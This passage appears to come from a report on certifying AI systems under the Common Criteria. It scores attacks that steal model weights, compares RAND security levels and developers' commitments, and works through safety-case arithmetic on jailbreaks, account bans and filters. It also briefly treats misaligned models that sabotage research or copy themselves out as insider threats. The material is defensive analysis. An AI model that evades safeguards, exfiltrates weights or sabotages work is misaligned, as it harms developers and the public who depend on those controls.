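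In the mail assistant, a mediator could be a short program that compares every outgoing address with a list the customer has approved. The laboratory would check that the program applies the rule correctly and that the model has no other way to send mail, without needing to predict what the model writes.

Nielson aims for EAL 2, the second-lowest assurance level. At this level, the developer describes the product's interfaces and basic design and supplies evidence of its own tests. The laboratory repeats some of those tests, adds its own, and looks for weaknesses that an attacker with basic attack potential could exploit. It doesn't inspect the source code. EAL 2 also has the practical advantage of being, according to Oracle's overview of Common Criteria, the highest level that mutual recognition covers when a vendor writes a custom Security Target without a shared profile.

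This approach is attractive mainly because it looks feasible within the current rules. But a mediator can protect only what a fixed rule can describe. An address check stops mail to strangers, but not a false summary of a contract or a reply that reveals too much to an approved correspondent. So this kind of certificate could provide considerable assurance about user data and tools, but very little about the model's intended behavior. For the longer term, Nielson suggests adding requirement packages to Protection Profiles to define guardrails for probabilistic outputs.

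*Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (ICCC, 2026), presented by Ilyes Azouani of the French company CLR Labs, proposes a modular Protection Profile for machine-learning systems in general. Instead of attacking the model itself, which the paper describes as current practice, evaluators would use traditional vulnerability analysis and penetration testing, which laboratories already know how to do. They would target AI-specific assets taken from prEN 18282, a draft European cybersecurity standard for the EU's AI Act. How much this would reveal depends on which assets are listed. Ordinary penetration testing works well for stored weights and user data, but if the list includes intended behavior, evaluators would probably still have to attack the model.

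The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has a broader project. It launched a working group in 2025 with French evaluation laboratories and other organizations. ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026) describes the result as generic approaches based on the Common Criteria, with some extensions, that don't target particular uses or assurance levels. The group is now seeking international approval. That matters because an extension that only one country accepts would force vendors to repeat evaluations elsewhere. (A separate ISO/IEC project, which ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026) covers, concerns attack potential for deep learning.)

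Some of the most useful work for hosted models comes from database evaluation. ICCC's *From DBMS to DBaaS* (2026) uses a draft module for databases sold as a cloud service to show how the criteria could apply to managed services. Its topics include where to draw the target's boundary, how to divide responsibilities between the service provider and the underlying platform, and how to write reusable requirements for isolating customers from one another. A hosted model raises all of these questions. According to ICCC's *Updating the DBMS cPP for Tomorrow* (2026), the community behind the database profile hopes its cloud module will serve as an example for other groups.

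Customer-controlled encryption keys, one item on the database list, work less well for AI models. A database can store encrypted records that its provider can't read, but a model normally has to process the prompt in readable form. Some cryptographic methods avoid this but are very slow. One that Zhou and colleagues describe took about five minutes per token on a fairly small model.

None of these speakers proposed abandoning the Common Criteria. In ICCC's *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), Mirko Malacario of Italy's cybersecurity agency explicitly argues for updating the standard rather than replacing it.

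### Whether evaluation needs repeatable outputs

Nielson's proposal starts from an objection to using the Common Criteria for language models. He argues that the standard is based on determinism, the expectation that a given input will produce a predictable, repeatable output. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Nielson thinks this makes it difficult, if not impossible, to apply the traditional methods for examining a product's design and testing it. The same objection would apply to any attempt to certify a model's behavior.

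The objection seems too strong as a general rule. A random number generator that produced the same sequence every time would be useless, and fingerprint readers never capture exactly the same image twice. Yet ICCC's program for the same week included a session on certifying random number generators and an update from the technical community for biometrics. Evaluators can judge these products by statistical properties, such as how often a reader accepts the wrong finger.

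An evaluation can be repeatable even when the product's outputs are not. ICCC's *Real-World Applications of AI in Common Criteria (for Labs and Vendors)* (2026) refers to the framework's "high demands on reproducibility" when discussing the tools that laboratories use in their own work. Two laboratories could run the same large set of attacks against a model and find nearly the same failure rate, even if no two answers matched word for word.

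Zhou and colleagues show how to write a precise requirement for a variable product. They want to express that a customer receives the model it paid for. Let M*(x) be the distribution of answers that the contracted model gives to prompt x, and S(x) the distribution that the service actually gives. The requirement is

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε for every prompt x in the agreed workload,

where D is an agreed measure of distance and ε is a small allowance for harmless numerical differences. (A companion condition requires the bill to match the tokens used.) Suppose the contracted model answers a question with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise. A service that says "yes" 68% of the time is off by 0.02, and one that says it 50% of the time is off by 0.20. If ε is 0.05, the service passes in one case and fails in the other, though any single answer would look normal in both.

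Testers can check such a requirement by sampling. Zhou and colleagues describe one method that compares a service's answers with answers from the published weights, using an average of ten samples per prompt. Its median chance of detecting a distortion was 77.4%. In an audit of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 differed from the published weights.

Sampling gives weaker assurance when failures are rare and severe. If a laboratory runs 3,000 independent attacks and none succeeds, it can say with 95% confidence that the success rate for attacks of that kind is below about 0.1%. A service that faces a million such attacks a day could still fail up to a thousand times daily.

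Attackers don't choose prompts at random, which is the larger difficulty. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of twelve defenses, most of which were originally reported to hold attackers to success rates near zero. When researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Even if a developer fixed the model's random choices so that a prompt nearly always got the same answer, the laboratory would still know little about what happens when an attacker changes a few words.

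A failure rate therefore means little without a description of the attacker. Zhou and colleagues recommend that testers fix the threat model, give the attacker full knowledge of the defense, and report how much computing power and how many queries the attack used. For example, a tester might report that an attacker who knows the filter and has 10,000 queries succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts. Common Criteria evaluations already rate resistance in a fairly similar way, by the effort an attack needs.

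## Describing who might steal or tamper with a model

An attacker who sends 10,000 queries to a model is fairly easy to specify, because the queries can be counted. A list of threats also has to cover people who break into the network, bribe an engineer or overwrite a file. Calling them "skilled hackers" isn't much help, because if a laboratory tries to break in and fails, nobody can tell whether the system is secure or the testers weren't skilled enough. The Common Criteria addresses this by scoring attack potential.

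### Scoring an attack

Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the manual that laboratories follow, calculates the score from five factors, and a higher score means a harder attack.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time, from looking for a weakness to finishing the attack | 0 for up to a day, 4 for up to a month, 7 for up to two months, rising to 19 for more than six months |
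| General expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, shared under a non-disclosure agreement 3, limited to certain teams 7, limited to a few individuals 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, less than a day 1, less than a month 4, a month or more 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke types 9 |

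The total falls into one of five bands: Basic (0–9), Enhanced-Basic (10–13), Moderate (14–19), High (20–24) or Beyond High (25 or more). The author of a specification chooses the band that the product must withstand, and the laboratory scores any attack that works. A product that must withstand High attacks fails if an attack scoring 21 points succeeds, but a successful attack scoring 25 points doesn't count against it.

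Suppose an outsider wants the weights of a hosted model, which take up two terabytes. The outsider tricks an engineer into revealing a password, explores the internal network and finds a backup copy of the weights. The storage server can send out at most one megabyte per second, so copying the file takes about 23 days. An evaluator might score the attack like this:

| Factor | Judgment | Points |
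|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Five weeks to get in and find the copy, then 23 days of copying | 7 |
| Expertise | Familiar with how such networks are secured, but no expert | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | The storage layout, which contractors know under a non-disclosure agreement | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 23 days of access | 4 |
| Equipment | A laptop and free software | 0 |
| Total | Moderate | 17 |

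The service would fail an evaluation that required resistance to Moderate attacks. It could still pass at EAL 2, the level Nielson aims for with language models, because EAL 2 requires resistance only to Basic attacks.

Tampering could be slightly easier than theft. If the stolen password also lets the outsider change files, altering a small part of the weights takes less than a day of access, and the total drops to 14.

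The window of opportunity can also be too short for an attack to work. If the password expires after two weeks and the outsider can't steal the new one, they don't have enough time to copy the file, so the methodology treats this route as not exploitable.

These scores are rough. Common Criteria says the point values aren't mathematically proven and may need adjusting for a particular technology. It also says that several weaknesses together can be easier to exploit than their separate scores suggest. The methodology describes attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but motivation isn't one of the five scored factors. The score therefore indicates how difficult an attack is, not how likely anyone is to attempt it.

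For frontier models, the more serious problem is that the scale's top band starts too low. One expert (6 points) working for more than six months (19 points) scores 25 using public information, unlimited access and an ordinary laptop, none of which add points. That score is Beyond High, which no assurance level requires a product to withstand. A large operation by an intelligence service would fall in the same band. Team size barely affects the score, since several proficient people still count as "proficient". This may be tolerable for a product such as an office printer, but a developer worried about foreign governments needs a scale that extends further.

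### Adapting the scores to deep learning

The five factors suit theft fairly well, because stealing model weights is a lot like stealing any other large file. They fit attacks on a model's behavior less well. For example, the window of opportunity can depend on how many copies of a device the attacker obtains, which matters for a smart card that breaks during an attack. For a hosted model, the number of queries would often be more relevant, but the table doesn't include it.

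ISO/IEC 25959, *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*, is meant to adapt the attack potential method to deep learning. ISO/IEC began the project on September 18, 2025, and lists it as a working draft. According to the ICCC session on the project, eight national standards bodies supported it, and its eight editors come from China, Korea, Japan and the United States.

The editors are writing realistic attack scenarios and intend to score the effort each one takes. The threats they have in mind include:

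- adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err
- data poisoning, which means planting harmful material in the training data
- model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model's answers.

The speaker also promised to cover language models and agents. But ISO's catalog entry for what appears to be the same project describes only an attack potential table for image recognition, for uses such as face recognition and autonomous driving. Language model developers probably shouldn't count on a ready-made table soon. The editors may later set up a project to try their metrics on a model target of evaluation. Until someone tests the metrics this way, it's hard to know whether two laboratories would give the same attack similar scores.

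Similar efforts exist outside the standards bodies. A white paper by Hub France IA (2026) rates how technically easy an attack on an AI system is by the time, resources, expertise, knowledge and access involved, which is nearly the same list. It rates the attack's impact separately.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research organization RAND, contains the best-known scale for attackers who want model weights. The scale sorts operations into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, according to the resources behind them.

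| Category | People and time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some expertise, several days | $1,000 | Nothing in place |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but start with access |
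| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from various professions, a year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

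Each category has a matching security level. A system at SL3, for example, can "likely thwart" OC3 operations. The wording is weaker for the highest level, SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations.

To work out what each level requires, RAND compiled 38 attack routes in nine categories, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. The theft scored above uses two of them, social engineering and an additional, less secure copy of the weights. RAND consulted 32 experts, and those who commented on a route rated how feasible it was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND then generally assigned each defense to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route it blocks. Eight routes scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company could reasonably ignore them if it plans only for criminals,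 but not if it plans for states.

The requirements rise steeply, from two independent layers of security at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL2 keeps the weights on servers and off employees' own devices, and SL3 adds restricted software interfaces that make the weights harder to copy. SL4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave. SL5 puts the weights on a completely isolated network, except when the model is in production use. RAND stresses that strong security against one route of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another, so hardened software does little against a bribed employee.

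The feasibility scores are for a single operation against an average technology company with only widely available defenses. If each operation has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The scores are a rough "center of mass" of expert opinion, not a measurement. The experts agreed much more about criminals than about states. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND suspects that the scores are too low, since most advanced state attacks never become public.

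RAND's analysis covers only theft of the weights, so a problem definition that includes tampering has to extend it. The analysis also mostly assumes that the state attacker is foreign. A developer would find it much harder to protect the weights from its own government if that government were willing to use its power at home.

RAND's categories cover the attackers that the attack potential scale groups together as Beyond High, but they don't give a laboratory a pass mark. No test team can reproduce a billion-dollar operation. An author could use both systems by naming OC4 as the threat agent, then using attack potential to score particular attacks for the laboratory to try. Passing those tests would be evidence only about the attacks tried and wouldn't establish that the system is secure against OC4.

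### Extending the scale to research secrets and to SL5

A competitor who can't get a model's weights may instead try to learn how to produce them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's scheme to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. It keeps the five categories of attacker and lists 44 attack routes. The six new routes include reading over someone's shoulder and getting information from a researcher in conversation.

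A cap on outgoing data can slow the theft of a two-terabyte file by weeks, but it does little to protect an important idea, which may fit in a few lines of code or a brief remark. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartmentalization, so that fewer people and machines hold the complete idea. Their experts judged several routes feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees. These routes depend more on the developer's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

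RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5, its highest security level, was "currently not possible" and that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. It saw no way to use off-the-shelf products and standard practices to defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), takes RAND's OC5 as its main adversary and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and new hardware. A developer that has prepared should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

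The draft partly avoids RAND's difficulty by focusing on internal use. Its main case is a developer close to fully automating its own AI research, where much of a model's value comes from internal work. The protected network supports training and internal use and has no connection to outside networks. This makes SL5 more plausible, but the draft doesn't show how to serve a model to millions of customers at that level. RAND had already said that production models would need more research and development.

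Thiergart and colleagues also define the assets more broadly than RAND did. They want to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the models, the research behind them, the models' inputs (which an attacker could poison) and their outputs (which an attacker could use to train an imitation). They count a misaligned model, one that might sabotage research or copy itself out, as a kind of insider threat. This version has no measures specific to that threat because, they argue, defenses against states largely overlap with defenses against it. That argument holds for a model that tries to send its weights out, but it is less convincing for one that quietly does bad research, because that model already has authorized access to the network.

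The draft leaves several large questions open, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough and whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in incoming data. SL5 is therefore better understood for now as a target than as a level any developer can claim.

### What laws and developers commit to

Public commitments vary a lot in how precisely they describe attackers. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks each signatory to set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its security measures should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects, given what its models can do now and soon. ALLAI's analysis of the code (2025) explains that the appropriate measures depend on this goal. A developer that doesn't expect states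 to attack it can therefore set and meet a lower goal.

The code also exempts some models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a template for a developer's compliance document, based mainly on the code. Its August 2025 version exempts a model from the protections for unreleased weights if a more capable model is openly available. This exemption is easy to defend, because a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free to download. But it depends on how the developer compares the models, since a model that is worse overall may be better at something dangerous.

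California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties. This covers both tampering and theft, and it includes everyone from a careless contractor to a foreign army without ranking them. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer could comply while defending itself only against criminals, as long as it described its approach accurately.

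The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has one of the more explicit exclusions. For models at its third safety level, security had to hold against criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies and broad, untargeted state campaigns. It excluded state programs that target Anthropic specifically, as well as about ten non-state groups with state-level backing. The stated reason was that further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't add much to the harm these groups could already do. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but other developers could use the same argument. The argument covers only what the thief would do with the model. A state could also pass the weights to a weaker group or lose them to one, and that group might benefit a great deal.

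Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework tied its recommendations to RAND's security levels, with higher levels for some of the more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework mostly listed types of controls, such as access management and layered defenses, without ranking the attackers they should stop.

| Document | Attackers named | Attackers excluded | Reason for the exclusion |
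|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Non-state outsiders, insiders, others the developer expects | None expressly; states may drop out if the developer doesn't expect them | Left to the developer |
| SB 53 | Internal and external parties | None | Not applicable |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, some insiders, untargeted state campaigns | States that target Anthropic; about ten groups with state-level backing | The model should add little to the harm they can do |
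| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Those covered by the recommended RAND level | By implication, attackers above that level | Follows from how dangerous the capability is |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No ranking | None expressly | None given |
| SL5 draft, 2026 | The most capable states; misaligned models | None, but no measures specific to misaligned models | Overlap with defenses against states |

Stating which attackers are excluded is more useful to a buyer or regulator than saying nothing, even though it looks worse. Anthropic gave a reason for leaving out targeted state attacks, which readers could dispute. OpenAI's list contains no stated exclusions, and readers can't tell from it which attackers the controls should stop.

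Naming an attacker doesn't show that the defenses against it work. Another RAND study looked at how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors get companies to adopt security standards. It found that an effective regime needs leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, verification of compliance, and enforcement. A developer's own commitment supplies at most the security requirements.

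### How AI assistance makes descriptions go stale

Both scales measure attackers by human effort, so their scores mean something different when software can do more of the work. Suppose a layman carries out the theft scored above, using a widely available AI agent to write the deceptive messages, explore the network and find the backup. Getting in takes less than a week instead of five weeks. Copying still takes 23 days, so the total time is just under a month.

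| Factor | Without AI | With AI | With AI and half the data rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Expertise | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 (Moderate) | 11 (Enhanced-Basic) | 20 (High) |

The attack drops a full band although the service hasn't changed. In the last column, the developer also halves the rate at which data can leave. The outsider then needs 46 days of access, assuming they can't find another copy on a faster server, and the attack becomes High. The numbers are illustrative, but defenses that force an attacker to spend a long time inside the network seem likely to stay effective longer than defenses that rely on attackers lacking skill.

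The total also depends on how easily attackers can get access to the AI system. Common Criteria counts equipment as bespoke if it is so specialized that its distribution is controlled. A restricted hacking model might meet that definition and add 7 points for equipment, which would raise the AI-assisted total from 11 to 18. The total would return to 11 once a similar model was freely available.

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measured how far models could get on their own through a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up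 to 59%, which required money but no extra skill from the person running the model.

In April 2026, the Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The network also had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The result doesn't show that the model could steal from a well-defended AI developer, but it makes it hard to assume that a long attack on a poorly defended network needs a skilled person at every step.

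AI agents affect RAND's categories in two ways. Some attackers move up a category, because an amateur with a good agent may now match an OC2 professional. RAND allows for this by defining the categories by operations "comparable to" a given team, so an attacker's abilities matter more than its label. Professionals have agents too, so each category may also become more capable than it was when the experts rated it. RAND notes that its scores describe feasibility at the time and could change substantially for some attack routes. A developer that promises security against OC3 should therefore state which year's OC3 capabilities it means.

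The Common Criteria partly accounts for attacks becoming easier over time. When a laboratory evaluates a product built from components that other evaluations have already covered, it normally doesn't have to re-examine vulnerabilities that were public before those evaluations. There is an exception if the attack potential needed to exploit a vulnerability has fallen significantly, for example because of new technology. AI agents could plausibly trigger that exception for many old vulnerabilities at once. But the exception applies only when a new evaluation begins. A Security Target that assumes attackers with Enhanced-Basic potential will keep that wording for as long as its certificate lasts, even if attacks that once required Moderate potential now require only Enhanced-Basic.

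## Listing misuse threats for a system with no fixed purpose

The attackers described so far want something the developer is trying to keep from them, such as model weights or research. A customer who asks a hosted model for help making a poison doesn't need to break into anything, because they already have an account and the service is built to answer questions.

This changes every part of a threat entry. The threat agent is an authorized user, the means is the target of evaluation, and the asset is the health or property of someone who may never have heard of the developer. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency, distinguishes *unauthorized access*, which is generally a break-in, from *unauthorized use*, in which someone misuses access they obtained legitimately. A typical method of unauthorized use is a *jailbreak*,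 a request worded to get around a model's safeguards. Passwords and encryption do little against a jailbreak because the user has already logged in.

### Why a firewall's list is easier to write

A firewall's maker can list its functions on a page: forwarding some traffic, blocking the rest, keeping a log and letting administrators change the rules. The network device profile can then assume that nobody uses the device as a general-purpose computer, and can examine how each function might fail.

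A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. The same service may draft a will, repair a payroll program and explain how an enzyme works. NIST lists this first among the difficulties of managing misuse, since people use models in fields the developer never considered. Assuming limited functionality would be false, because customers pay for the generality. STRIDE doesn't help much with listing misuse, because a harmful question crosses the same trust boundaries as a harmless one.

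Listing what the model can do isn't enough to identify misuse threats. Serious harm usually takes a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. One capability can also be part of several threats. NIST gives the example of automated discovery of software flaws, which a criminal group and a state would use differently. The threat modeler also has to work out who would use each capability, and for what.

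The victims are also hard to fit in, because an asset is supposed to have an owner, and the developer doesn't own the public's health. An author can instead write the harm as an organizational security policy, which doesn't need an owner or an attacker.

### Usage policies as security policies

Developers already have documents that resemble such policies. A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with a model. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives the example "users are not allowed to use the model to perform malicious cyber attacks". That rule binds the user, and a laboratory can't test whether users will follow it. The Institute therefore suggests rewriting it as a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks.

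The rewritten rule works as an objective for the system, but it is absolute, so a single successful jailbreak means the system has failed it. Almost any service would fail, because current safeguards are often brittle. NIST notes that a model that declines a harmful request will often comply once someone rephrases it. The Institute recommends that developers also state their assumptions and which threat actors they have in mind. A service could plausibly meet the requirement "The safeguards must stop a novice who has two weeks to spend", and a tester could show if it didn't.

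### Capability thresholds as a filter

A usage policy may prohibit far more uses than anyone will test in depth. Developers narrow the list with *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", the company must also sufficiently reduce those risks during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

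The table compares the wording of four thresholds. The High thresholds appear in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the AI Lab Watch blog. The Critical threshold appears in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The last row comes from the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Threshold | Actor | Starting skill | Outcome |
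|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | "Novice" actors | "A basic relevant technical background" | They can create known biological or chemical threats, with meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | None named | None named | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" |
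| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | None named | None needed; the model works "without human intervention" or from a high-level goal | Working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or novel attacks from start to finish |
| Anthropic, 2025, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Individuals or groups | Basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | They can create or obtain such weapons and deploy them, with significant help from the model |

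The two rows on weapons are almost threat entries. The cyber rows describe only a capability, so an author would have to add the threat agents, probably with separate entries for criminals and states.

Even the biological threshold omits the share of novices the model has to enable, which a tester would need to know. The AI Lab Watch post objects that it's unclear whether the model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. A developer could defend either reading, though they differ by a factor of ten thousand.

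Crossing a threshold can change which threats a developer must address. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had designated Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's safeguards therefore had to address, even inside the company, cyberattacks by a model that needs no human guidance at each step.

Harms without a threshold don't get this treatment. NIST's draft is similarly limited, covering deliberate misuse but not accidents. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a US advocacy group, notes that the draft also doesn't help developers prevent biased models or unlawful discrimination. The group considers the narrow scope understandable and welcomes NIST's openness about it. Still, a buyer could mistake a list of catastrophic misuses for a list of everything that can go wrong.

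Developers also don't explain well how they find the risks they list. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The median score was 18% overall and 16% for risk identification. The criteria adapt practice from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where products have a fixed purpose, so some of the shortfall may reflect the greater difficulty of identifying risks for a system without one, rather than carelessness.

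The filters are changing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework, and no finished revision appears to be out yet. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal duties such as those under the EU's AI Act, may define catastrophic risk differently. If so, a harm could need an entry under one framework but not the other.

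### The British and American guidance as specifications

The AI Security Institute recommends five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. NIST sets seven objectives, from identifying misuse risks to publishing how the developer manages them. These objectives center on the *threat profile*, which consists of the malicious task, the actor, how the actor would use the model, and how that use would cause harm. Both sets of guidance are voluntary, and neither follows the Common Criteria's format, but most of their elements have rough equivalents in it.

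| Common Criteria | AI Security Institute | NIST draft |
|---|---|---|
| Threat agent | Threat actors considered | Threat actor in the profile |
| Adverse action | The prohibited use | The malicious task and how the model helps with it |
| Organizational security policy | A line from a usage policy, commitment or safety framework | Legal obligations and the developer's own risk tolerance |
| Assumption | "Any assumptions being made" | Existing barriers, such as limited access to materials |
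| Objective for the system | The safeguard requirement | Safeguards proportionate to the risk |
| Objective for the environment | No separate field | Protections by others, such as screening of DNA orders |
| Evidence | Red-teaming and other tests, preferably with third parties | Red-teaming by people whose resources match the actor's |

Unlike the Common Criteria, NIST also asks developers to describe how they chose their threat profiles and why they judged the coverage adequate. This would let reviewers question the list itself, which evaluators under the Common Criteria take as given. The Institute's list of safeguards also usefully includes *maintenance safeguards*, which keep the other safeguards effective as new jailbreaks appear.

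The match is weakest for the environment. A company that buys a firewall receives the guidance and can lock its own server room. For misuse, the environment includes every company that sells synthetic DNA and every hospital with unpatched computers. A developer can write "suppliers shall screen their orders" as an objective, but no customer of the developer could carry it out. NIST recommends collaborating with such parties, which is sensible but much weaker than an obligation.

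Neither document has a successor so far. In September 2026, the Institute's web page still had the same five steps and promised updates. NIST's January 2025 notice presented the second public draft, which followed comments from more than 70 experts. A final version doesn't seem to have appeared. NIST has recently turned to incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* (November 2026), NIST's updated incident-response guide may get a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

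### One complete entry

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) supplies most of what a full entry needs. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. This one concerns an assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The entry below applies the paper's definitions to a biological agent. The numbers for bans, delays and acceptable risk are invented for illustration.

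| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | One person acting alone, with less than $30,000 |
| Starting skill | Little or no experience in biology |
| Access | An ordinary account on the hosted service |
| Attempts | Ten people a year try, each for more than two weeks; the service bans an account after 8 blocked requests |
| Outcome | The person makes a known agent that can cause large-scale harm |
| Objective for the system | The assistant shall add fewer than 0.01 successful attempts a year |
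| Objective for the environment | An outside identity service shall make replacing a banned account take at least two days |
| Test | A red team tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests; a separate team tries to get around the identity checks |

A *red team* is a group that the developer pays to attack its own safeguards. Clymer and colleagues want its members to be more competent than the novices they stand in for, with at least the same resources and no stake in the company. In the main test, the developer tells them when it would have banned them, but lets them continue and adds the time they would have needed to get a new account. It estimates that time from a separate test of identity checks. Experts then adjust for illegal tricks that the testers can't try.

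To turn the red team's results into a risk, Clymer and colleagues calculate the expected yearly harm as

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds. Safeguards work by delay. Someone who makes Q requests a day would need r/Q days to get r answers from an unprotected assistant. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent evading them. The assistant's contribution is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant at all.

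A simple version counts successes instead of damage (D = 1). Suppose half of the people still trying give up every 30 days, and 1% of those who last long enough succeed. The project takes 240 days without an assistant and 30 days with an unprotected one, which is the time needed to get 90 answers at three a day.

Now add the safeguards. The filter blocks four out of five harmful requests, so 90 answers come with about 360 blocked requests. At 8 per account that means 45 bans, and at two days each they add 90 days, for a total of 120. One in 16 people lasts that long, compared with one in 256 for the 240-day project. The assistant adds

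10 × 0.01 × (1/16 − 1/256) ≈ 0.006

successes a year, or roughly one every 170 years, and the service meets its objective.

| Variant | Days needed | Added successes a year | Meets the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 30 | 0.050 | No |
| Ban after 8 blocked requests | 120 | 0.006 | Yes |
| Ban after 40 blocked requests | 48 | 0.033 | No |
| No filter or bans, vetting stops 95% of would-be attackers | 30 | 0.002 | Yes |
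| No filter or bans, vetting stops 75% of would-be attackers | 30 | 0.012 | No |

Raising the limit from 8 to 40 blocked requests makes the service fail, even though the model and the filter are the same. A product team might well raise it because biology teachers keep losing their accounts. The entry therefore has to include the number of permitted attempts, or the test result could stop applying without anyone noticing.

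The result is just as sensitive to numbers that nobody can measure well. If twenty people a year try instead of ten, the service with the 8-request limit adds 0.012 successes and fails. Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgment for such inputs and call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They accept that some of its assumptions are false, and argue that developers can choose conservative values.

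Someone may also publish a *universal jailbreak*, a method that unlocks practically any answer. Clymer and colleagues suppose that the developer would restore its safeguards or restrict access within a month. In their simulation, risk took three months to rise above the threshold, so the developer would have responded in time. In the example above, a novice who started on the day of publication could finish in 30 days, just as the developer's month ended. The approach fits slow projects best, and Clymer and colleagues leave harms that take only a few days as an open problem.

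### Vetted users

In the table's last two variants, the developer removes the filter and the bans and admits only people whose identity and profession it has checked. Meeting the objective then depends entirely on the vetting, which has to stop about 80% of would-be attackers.

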